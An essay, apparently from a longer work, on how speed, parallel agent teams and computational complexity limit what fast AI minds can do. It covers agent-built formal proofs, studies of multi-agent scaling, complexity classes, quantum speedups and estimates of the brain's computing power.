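Large teams of AI agents have had their clearest successes in checking mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic says the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and that the agents wrote about six billion tokens. Using many agents saved time, since one copy would have needed 60 days just to write that many tokens, even at 1,150 tokens per second, the ideal speed for a single user in Epoch AI's example.

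The first attempts failed. The agents soon lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated each other's work. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University that keeps a map of all the theorems and how they depend on each other. Agents used the map to decide what to prove next. They could also search plain-language descriptions to find theorems they could reuse. Prove2Me is a good example of what Trammell means by parallelization technology.

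Proofs suit parallel work by many agents. A theorem has an exact statement, so an agent can rely on it before anyone has proved it, and later steps don't have to wait for earlier ones. Lean, the program that checks the proofs, can test each piece separately. Any valid proof of a theorem will do, so agents working on neighbouring pieces don't have to agree on their methods.

A false statement could waste the work of every agent that relied on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at planning. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening.

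The agents also had a plan to follow, because mathematicians had already published the proof. No one can lay out the theorems in a proof that hasn't been found yet. Andrew Wiles, who found this proof, spent a year repairing a gap in it, and the repair came from an approach he had earlier discarded.

The same advantages applied to the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, had finished it in 24 days. OpenAI's run over about 4,000 mathematics problems was even easier to divide, because the problems were separate. Ten times as many problems would have needed more chips but hardly any more coordination. We can't tell from the run whether extra copies would have solved any one problem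 sooner.

In November, 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The run was about nine times faster than the one in August and used perhaps ten to forty times as many agents. Some of the speedup probably came from the newer model.

### Teams of agents under test

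Controlled studies show more mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving teams the same total computing as single agents. The best kind of team did 81 percent better than a single agent on a test of financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse on a planning test set in Minecraft.

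The records of the agents' actions show why. In the financial test, a single agent searched the sources one at a time and ran out of steps before it had covered enough of them, while a team could divide them up. Crafting an item in Minecraft took a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the material and craft. In a team, only the third agent did anything useful, because the first was assigned to research the recipe, which could be looked up instantly, and the second to check supplies that every agent could already see.

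The study held total computing fixed, so each agent in a team had less of it. The results therefore show when splitting a computing budget is a bad idea, which is a harsher test than adding agents to an existing team.

Splitting information among agents also lowers performance. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared a single agent that had all the data with groups of agents that each held part of it and had to work out an answer together. Groups of two performed 15 to 49 percent worse than the single agent. On the harder tasks, groups of 50 performed 80 to 100 percent worse.

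Programming falls between financial research and crafting. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked agents to build whole programs, working alone or allowed to delegate to other agents. On randomly chosen tasks, the helpers added only 1 to 5 percentage points to the share of tests the programs passed, and they made a run cost up to 3.8 times as much.

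Teams of agents didn't save much time either. In one set of tasks, a lone agent took 39 minutes on average, and an agent with helpers, typically seven to ten, took 40. These tests ran the whole program, so none could pass until the main agent had written the file that connected the pieces, which it did later than a lone agent did. In another set, the tests checked each piece separately. After five minutes, the team was passing 47 percent of them and the lone agent 17 percent, but their final scores were close.

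The helpers were more useful on hard tasks, but their benefit shrank with each new model. The average gain fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the early gain seems to have come from extra checking, which the newer model did by itself. Kim and colleagues similarly found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time.

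A team can also be too big. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, while 100 form 4,950. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total when a group doubled from 10 agents to 20, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports that adding agents raises each one's efficiency at first, until the added coordination offsets the gains.

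*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use 100 agents on problems where a program can score every attempt. The agents worked alone, with only the best result counting, or as one team that shared notes on a forum, or as ten separate teams of ten. On all four tasks where the researchers tested the single large team, the ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30 percent. The large team did worse with 100 agents than with 64.

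Their explanation is statistical. If N separate teams try a problem, the best score should be roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

where μ is a team's average score and σ is the spread of scores. Working together raises the average, and having more teams gives more chances of a lucky result. One giant team gets no benefit from luck, because it makes only one attempt. But luck runs out quickly too. Going from 100 attempts to a million raises the second term only from about 3σ to 5.3σ, so a vast number of independent copies would be little better than a few hundred unless they learned from each other.

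On one machine-learning task, giving an agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. Doubling the agent's speed would presumably have helped just as little, since an agent working twice as fast for 6 hours should do about as well as one working for 12. But this was only one task and a fairly small model, and a better model might have made more use of the extra time.

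No one seems to have run Trammell's test with large groups, but some papers have tried small versions. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, but no better on the fourth, which was research on training nanochat, another small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) had more success with nanochat. Its agents formed separate teams for the model's architecture, its training schedule and the method for adjusting its weights, so they explored several directions at once. But in *Athanor* (2026), a team of research agents all settled on the same collection of training data. These results fit Trammell's worry that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, but they also suggest that dividing the work sensibly can help.

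### How machines could get round the limits

Optimists reply that AI systems can improve slow tools and clumsy ways of working together. Prove2Me, for example, keeps theorem statements and their proofs in separate files, so that Lean spends less time compiling. Business Today reports that Fable 5.2 helped rewrite a software service in a faster programming language, and that the new version started about 26 times faster. Software tools are probably the easiest bottleneck to remove, since agents can rewrite as many of them as their computing power allows.

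Experiments are harder to speed up. A good simulator can replace some of them and runs faster on faster chips. But researchers can trust a simulator only where someone has compared it with reality, so research into poorly understood biology or materials still needs real experiments. Agents can also run more experiments at once. In *ENPIRE* (2026), several agents each tested ideas on their own robot and copied successful training methods from one another. Adding more agents and robots greatly reduced the time they needed to find a method that worked reliably. This approach requires a robot for every agent, and it can't shorten an experiment that takes a year.

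Machines should have their biggest advantage over people in coordination, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share everything they write. The studies show that present-day agents often waste this advantage. But Anthropic, after failed attempts, completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by changing how the agents shared their work. If such improvements are common, the limit on useful team size could rise quickly, though perhaps not as quickly as the number of copies.

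Other people's decisions are the hardest obstacle to remove. Companies can hand more of their decisions to AI systems, and competition will push them to. But if a regulator requires two years of safety data, an applicant must spend two years collecting it, however fast it thinks.

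## What the theory of computation says about limited time and memory

Time and memory limit even a fast mind that only has to think and doesn't have to wait for slow experiments or other people's decisions. Deutsch argues that an artificial mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and that people can increase both. His critics reply that a big enough difference in speed or memory is a difference in kind.

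Universality assumes unlimited memory and puts no limit on time, so it can't settle what a computer can do when both are limited. A real computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so some programs will always be too big for it.

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory that a problem needs grow with the problem's size. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers have neglected the field. The difference between a calculation that takes 10 seconds and one that takes 10^(10^10) seconds surely matters to philosophers, even if the difference between 10 seconds and 20 may matter only to engineers.

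### The cost of changing machines

Any universal machine can imitate any other, but the imitation takes extra steps. Suppose a Turing machine has to check whether a text of a million letters reads the same backwards. With two tapes, it can copy the text onto the second tape, wind one tape back and read the two in opposite directions, which takes about 3 million steps. With one tape, it has to compare the first letter with the last, then the second with the second-last, moving across the remaining text each time. That takes about 500 billion steps. Frederick Hennie proved in 1965 that every one-tape program for this task has this kind of growth, in which doubling the text quadruples the work.

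A second tape removes most of the slowdown. Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that a two-tape machine can imitate a machine with any number of tapes, turning a job of T steps into one of roughly T × log T steps. A trillion-step job slows down by a factor of about 40, times a constant that depends on the machine. Ordinary computers do better still. Each instruction on one chip translates into a limited number of instructions on another, so the slowdown is a fixed factor, often between a few and a hundred.

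Moving a program between ordinary digital machines doesn't make a manageable problem hopeless. It could still ruin a conversation, since a slowdown of 40 times stretches a five-second pause to more than three minutes. The slowdown is also far larger when one processor has to simulate many that work at once. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, and a processor that updated a billion of them per second, one at a time, would need 28 hours to update them all once. Avoiding this delay requires hardware that also does many things at once.

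### The lookup-table mind

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test without thinking. Its makers write down everything an interrogator might say, up to some length of conversation, and choose a sensible reply at each point. The machine just looks up the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply beside it.

Suppose the interrogator asks ten questions of ten words each, and that grammar and good sense leave only ten possibilities for each word. There are 10^10 possible first questions, so the table needs 10^10 first replies. Each first question can be followed by any of 10^10 second questions, so the table needs 10^20 second replies. By the eighth question it needs 10^80 entries, about one for every atom in the observable universe, and by the tenth it needs 10^100. (Choi's figure of 10^400, mentioned earlier, also included nonsense.)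 A million times more storage would cover only six more words.

Aaronson uses a table like this against Penrose. He supposes that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them decided that the other was conscious. A table covering every such exchange would be absurdly large but finite, so a computer could in principle follow it. So if computers can't pass the Turing test, it isn't because the task is uncomputable. Penrose had replied that a computer could also contain a list of false theorems, and that a machine that was right by chance would understand nothing. Aaronson answers that this gives up on finding a test that people can pass and computers can't, and that if we have to look inside the machine anyway, theorems about what machines can compute won't help.

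Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have made a better argument by claiming that any program able to pass the Turing test would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If so, no program could do much better than the lookup table, and no computer in the observable universe could simulate a brain. In 2011 Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this claim and saw little hope of proving it even if it was true.

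Language models now provide strong evidence against the claim that ordinary conversation requires resources that grow exponentially with its length. A model's weights take up the same space however long the conversation lasts. Each new token draws on the earlier ones, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the length, far slower than exponentially. Aaronson also mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. The success of training counts against that too.

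The lookup table is also a good reason to include efficiency in our definition of intelligence. The table gets the highest score under Legg and Hutter's definition, even though its makers did all the thinking when they filled it in. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as using enough memory to minimize computing, and argues that code that mostly computes, rather than solving anything, is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. People impress us when they handle a question nobody prepared them for, in a few seconds, with a brain that fits in a skull. If that is part of intelligence, Deutsch can't treat speed and memory as side issues. How much more a mind could do with more speed and memory is a separate question.

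### What a million-fold speedup buys

Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if its number of steps grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. They call it inefficient if the number of steps grows exponentially, as 2^n does. The table below gives the largest problem a machine could solve in a trillion steps, and the largest it could solve in the same time if it ran a million times faster.

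| Steps needed | Largest n at first | Largest n after the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1 quintillion |
| n² | 1 million | 1 billion |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2^n | 39 | 59 |
| n! (n × (n−1) × … × 1) | 14 | 19 |

In the same amount of time, a machine that is a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times as large if its method takes n² steps, but only about twenty more items if its method tries every combination of n items. Polynomial and exponential growth differ in kind, and a machine needs a better method, rather than more speed, to get from one to the other.

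Aaronson admits that the distinction between polynomial and exponential time can mislead. A method that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential, but in practice it would be much faster than a polynomial one that takes n^10000. But such cases are rare, and the distinction hardly ever depends on details such as how many tapes a machine has.

### What anyone has proved about hard problems

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, even if they are hard to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. It is easy to check a proposed group by looking up all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying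 every possible group. This is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, which means that an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for everything in NP.

If P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast enough to use, it would help a mind more than any new chip. Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that a machine could then find any proof of reasonable length, and so replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

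Whether P equals NP was still an open problem on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believed they were different and didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96 percent confident that they were different and thought a proof might come at any time. The day before Aaronson wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI had published proofs of an algebraic version of the conjecture that P and NP differ. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Circuits that add and multiply can compute the determinant efficiently, but both companies' models proved that such circuits for the permanent have to grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

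Other beliefs about hard problems have turned out to be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that finding values that satisfy a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that the hypothesis was false. So for any δ, however small, some method needs only about 2^(δn) steps. If δ is 1/100, a computer a million times faster can handle about 2,000 more variables in the same time, compared with 20 more if δ is 1. This doesn't mean that anyone has a practical method. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi about 25 years earlier, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that there will be no immediate consequences for almost anyone.

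It is very hard to prove that a problem needs a lot of computing. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found an important result of this type in a long OpenAI paper about multiplying matrices. It shows that circuits that check a list for duplicates need a number of logic gates that grows slightly faster than the length of the input. Earlier results on comparable problems had not proved even this much for general circuits.

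With so few proofs, nobody can show that thinking takes exponential resources, or rule out that a more intelligent mind could find shortcuts we have missed. The answer to P versus NP might make little practical difference. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP but the method for solving NP problems could be too slow to use, or that P and NP could differ while neural networks do well on the problems people care about. In 2026, language models proved hundreds of theorems without any efficient general method for finding proofs.

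### Problems that more processors can't shorten

A million people can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Other problems don't seem to split up like this. In the circuit value problem, the task is to work out the final output of a circuit of logic gates, given the circuit diagram and its inputs. If each gate takes its input from the one before, the obvious method is to go through them in order, and nobody has found a general way to take far fewer rounds without using an impractically large number of processors.

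*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if a circuit can solve it with a polynomial number of gates and a depth that grows no faster than some power of log n, where n is the size of the input. Depth is the number of layers of gates a signal has to pass through. The paper calls every other problem inherently serial. The circuit value problem is P-complete, so if it were parallel, every problem in P would be too. The paper assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which complexity theorists widely believed but had not proved as of 2025.

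One of the paper's examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each either on or off. Eight rules determine a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, the cells can imitate any Turing machine, so there should be no general shortcut for predicting the row many steps later.

If the assumption is correct, adding more minds can't always make up for slower thinking. On an inherently serial problem, a million people working together couldn't keep up with one mind that thought a million times faster. But these results are about the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many instances of a serial problem may have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

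### One pass through a language model

Language models illustrate how much depth matters. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks in which each layer combines information from different tokens. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass takes the same number of sequential steps whether the input is ten tokens or ten thousand.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what follows from this. Their theorem assumes that the number of layers doesn't grow with the input and that the network's numbers have limited precision. A single pass can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates. (Besides the usual logic gates, these circuits can use gates that report what the majority of their inputs are.)

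Imagine a ball under one of five cups, and a list of swaps. Complexity theorists think that finding the ball is outside TC⁰ if the list can be any length. If so, no transformer can answer correctly in one pass for every list, although a large one could handle all the lists up to some length. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap has a much easier job, because each pass has to deal with only one swap. (The cup problem isn't inherently serial in Liu and colleagues' sense. A team could combine the swaps in pairs and finish 1,000 of them in 10 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and the number of layers doesn't.)

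Merrill and Sabharwal also proved how much written-out reasoning adds. If the number of reasoning tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve problems like the one with the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The last two results assume a slight change to how standard transformers rescale their numbers, and a context long enough to hold all the reasoning. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

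The serial scaling hypothesis is that for many important problems, including reasoning and planning, more parallel computing isn't enough and models need to take more steps in sequence. Liu and colleagues support it with other researchers' experiments. On four sets of mathematics problems, models did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a vote among the answers from many short ones, using the same number of tokens. In a task of moving a simulated humanoid body, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096.

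These experiments fit the hypothesis but are weaker evidence than the theorems might make them seem. The paper argues that school mathematics is probably inherently serial because solving a problem resembles working through a circuit of additions and multiplications. But a typical school problem takes only a few steps, and theorems about inputs of unlimited length have little bearing on problems that short. The hypothesis is more convincing for long simulations, where each state depends on the one before.

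Diffusion models might avoid the delay of generating one token at a time, because they start with noise and refine many parts of an output at once. Liu and colleagues prove that if the refining network is in TC⁰, the whole model stays within TC⁰, even with infinitely many refining steps. The theorem assumes that training has worked well and that the range of possible outputs doesn't become more complex as the input grows. Under those conditions, a diffusion model can't replace long reasoning.

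### Universality is cheap

A language model with a finite context isn't universal, but adding an external memory can make it so. Dale Schuurmans proved this in 2023 for Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. The memory holds the tape of a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. At each step, a simple program puts the current symbol into a prompt for the current state. The model replies with what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, and the program copies this back into memory. There are only 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check that the model handled them correctly. The proof required no change to the weights, but it assumes that the memory can grow without limit and that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

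The result is correct, but it uses a very large model as a table with 30 lines. The model performs about a trillion arithmetic operations for every token it writes, and a tiny chip could do the same job. Rule 110 needs only eight lines. So a row of cells, a pocket computer and a language model with a big enough memory can all compute the same things, and whatever makes one of them more intelligent than another has to be its program, its speed or its usable memory. Deutsch would say that it is the program. (How well practical memory systems work is a separate matter.)

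### Would quantum hardware change this?

A quantum computer can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't, but it may be exponentially faster at some tasks. With Shor's algorithm, it could factor an n-digit number in polynomial time, while the best known method for ordinary computers takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. Communications of the ACM reports that many experts believe ordinary computers will never solve such problems as fast as quantum computers, but haven't been able to prove it.

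Researchers have proved that quantum computers have an advantage on some specially designed tasks. SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computers Just Reached the Holy Grail* (2025) describes an experiment in which a team used two IBM processors on a version of Simon's problem, which involves finding a hidden pattern. The gap between quantum and ordinary performance roughly doubled with each extra variable. Chip.pl's *Nastała bezwarunkowa supremacja kwantowa. Teksańscy badacze zakończyli wieloletni spór* (2025) reports that a team at the University of Texas at Austin completed a task with 12 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and proved that any ordinary method would need at least 62 bits of memory. Claims without this kind of proof have not held up as well. In 2019, Google said that its quantum processor had taken under four minutes to do a calculation that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years.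 A laboratory in Shanghai later did the same calculation on a conventional supercomputer in 14 seconds.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which it had found with an internal Anthropic model. The conjecture, from 2009, implies a limit on quantum speedups. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains the argument:

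1. A quantum algorithm reads parts of a long string of bits and answers yes or no. If it makes T reads, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T.
2. The theorem is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably from input to input, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on its value. For degree d, the influence is at least about 1/d⁶.
3. An ordinary computer can find that bit and read it. It then does the same with the polynomial that remains, until the value barely depends on the unread bits.
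4. By then the computer knows the quantum algorithm's probable answer for most strings, and the number of reads it has made is only polynomial in T.

The theorem holds for most inputs to yes-or-no questions about random-looking data, and it counts only how often a computer reads the data. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, which relies on a repeating pattern, or the simulation of physics and chemistry. It also doesn't cover problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that an exponential speedup is possible for some of these problems, even with random data.

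Quantum hardware could be very valuable to people or machines designing drugs or materials. But as Schwitzgebel pointed out, there is little sign that human abilities need it. Quantum computers also don't solve hard problems by trying every answer at once. For a search with no structure to exploit, the best quantum method takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, so 2^n becomes 2^(n/2), which is still exponential.

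### When more speed becomes a difference in kind

Complexity theory supports Deutsch more than his critics sometimes admit, because researchers have found no type of explanation that a fast digital mind could reach and a slow one could not, given enough time and storage. When a problem needs exponential time, every mind soon gets stuck as the problem grows, and a mind that is a million times faster can handle only slightly larger cases. The largest improvements come from better methods, which people can also learn.

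But "given time and storage" is a big assumption, because a person lives for only about 80 years. In that time, a mind that thinks a million times faster could solve problems that would take a person up to 80 million years of thought. Hiring more people wouldn't help if the problem is inherently serial.

Pencil and paper don't fully make up for a small memory either. The one-tape machine had room for the whole text but still took about 170,000 times as many steps as the two-tape machine, because its head had to keep moving back and forth along the tape. A person who can hold only a few items in mind and has to look up everything else is slowed in a similar way.

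Suppose an argument has 100 billion steps, each depending on the one before. A person who checked one step per second would need more than 3,000 years, while a mind a million times faster would need about 28 hours. A computer could do the checking, as Deutsch suggests, but then the person would know the conclusion was correct without having followed the reasoning.

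## How much computing a human-level mind needs

The amount of computing a digital mind needs affects how fast it could think and how many such minds anyone could afford to run. Complexity theory doesn't provide a figure, so people usually estimate it from the brain.

An estimate based on the brain gives an amount of computing that should be enough for a human-level mind, provided someone has the right software, but it may not be the minimum. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, but a better design might use far fewer.

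### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and relies most on a count of the signals that pass between neurons:

1. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons. They connect at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, where a pulse from one neuron affects the next.
2. An average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second.
3. So between 10^13 and 10^15 pulses arrive at synapses every second.
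4. Calculating the effect of one pulse on the receiving neuron takes 1 to 100 FLOP. The simplest models need about one operation, and the rest is an allowance for complications. This comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.
5. The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Models of this use 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

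The count leaves out most of the chemistry inside cells. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron can affect behavior only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest. He accepts that other signals, such as nitric oxide, may matter, but doubts they would add much to the total, because they are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary pulses. He is less sure about learning, though he thinks the computing it needs plausibly falls within the same range.

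In his 2020 report "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?", Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist, that the experts disagree, and that the ones he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

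### Scaling up from one part of the brain

An older method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling by size gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

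Moravec checked this estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that had just beaten Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured how efficiently people play chess, so almost any fraction would have seemed plausible.

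The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in the light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully may need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20. The scaling is also uncertain. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10^13. Carlsmith considers scaling factors from a thousand to a million.

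Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex. A small image-classification program uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures per second, which is about as fast as people can recognise them. If matching people would take 100 times as much computing, and the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity, then the whole brain's capacity is equivalent to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these assumptions very made-up.

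Physics puts a rough ceiling on how much computing a human-level machine needs. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. A human-level machine might still need more, because the brain may get its results from operations quite unlike FLOPs.

### Why the estimates disagree

Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), lists more than twenty earlier estimates, including several by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a separate estimate for each level of detail at which someone might copy a brain, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes three of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give one of the highest recent estimates in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023).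 Partly because of this estimate, they put the chance that machines could do a person's work for under $25 an hour by 2043 at only 16 percent, even if the software existed.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Scaling up from the retina | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Every synapse working 200 times a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Scaling up from models of brain regions | 10^14 to 10^15 |
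| Kurzweil, 2005 | Upper bound for reproducing a personality | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Same | Pulses of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Same | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Same | Chemical concentrations inside cells | 10^25 |
| Same | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
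| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | The brain's own computing | 10^20 to 10^21 |

These differences greatly affect how much hardware a mind would need. The 72-chip rack described earlier is rated at 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. On paper, it could run 720 minds if each needed 10^15 FLOP/s, but if a mind needed 10^21 FLOP/s, running one would take about 1,400 racks.

Much of the disagreement is about what the computer has to do. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how to emulate a brain, and most people at a workshop on the subject expected that to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith requires only that the machine can do the same tasks as a brain.

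Even people who count the same signals can get very different totals. Kurzweil's 1999 figure is based on synapses working at least 200 times as often as in Carlsmith's. Kurzweil's 2005 upper bound also allows 1,000 calculations for each signal, because signals can interact in complicated ways on a neuron's branches. The total also depends on whether the computer updates idle synapses. A program that updates 10^15 synapses every millisecond makes 10^18 updates per second. If each synapse receives one pulse per second, a program that updates it only when a pulse arrives makes 10^15.

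Neuroscientists can't yet test which details a brain model can safely leave out. They can't record every input to a neuron in a living animal, so they can't check whether a simple model of that neuron would respond correctly. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Experts therefore rely on their starting assumptions. Some accept a simple model until someone shows that it fails, while others include every detail that hasn't been proven irrelevant.

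Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very uncertain about how much computing power artificial general intelligence will need. They think there is an 80 percent chance that the amount is within four powers of ten of the brain's, a range of 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

### Comparing a brain with a language model

Programs that now do some of the brain's work provide another kind of evidence. Kimi K2.6, whose weights are public, uses roughly 30 billion of its trillion weights for each token, which takes 6 × 10^10 FLOP at two operations per weight. Steinhardt took human thinking speed to be 380 words per minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second. Kimi therefore needs around 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s to produce words as fast as a person thinks them, about 1/2,000 of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s.

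This comparison could overstate the model's efficiency relative to the brain. While a person thinks in words, their brain is also seeing, keeping the body upright and learning from what happens, whereas Kimi's weights don't change as it runs. Models also often write thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that a person solves with a few words and a sketch. If Kimi needed 2,000 tokens for every token's worth of human thought, it would use as much computing as the brain is estimated to use.

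The calculation also leaves out the computation for attending to earlier text, which grows with context length. And chips are idle much of the time while data moves from memory. In Epoch AI's idealised example, a full rack generates 670,000 tokens per second, but at 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token that uses only about 6 percent of its rated arithmetic capacity. A model therefore needs much more hardware than its FLOP count suggests.

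On the other hand, 380 words per minute may be far too high for people. Someone who writes a careful 1,000-word report in an eight-hour day uses about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, if the brain does 10^15 per second. Kimi could write 1,000 words with about 8 × 10^13, and even a hundred drafts would take less than a thousandth of the person's total. Kimi also has to handle users' questions on subjects as varied as law, chemistry and Portuguese grammar, so a machine that only had to match one person might need a smaller network.

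Kimi is not a human-level mind, so these figures don't establish how little computing such a mind needs. But open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, and the best models now prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't. Estimates of 10^20 FLOP/s and above look much too high for work with text and symbols, though they are harder to dismiss for a robot that must learn new physical skills as quickly as a child does.

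### Synapses and weights

Estimates of storage vary almost as much. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 terabytes. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that a brain simulation would need 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step instead of storing them. By comparison, Kimi's weights take up half a terabyte.

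The brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as Kimi has weights. This accounts for most of the gap in computing between them, because the brain uses each synapse about as often as Kimi, running at human speed, uses each weight. Kimi at that speed uses each weight about once every four seconds on average, which is within Carlsmith's range for how often a neuron fires.

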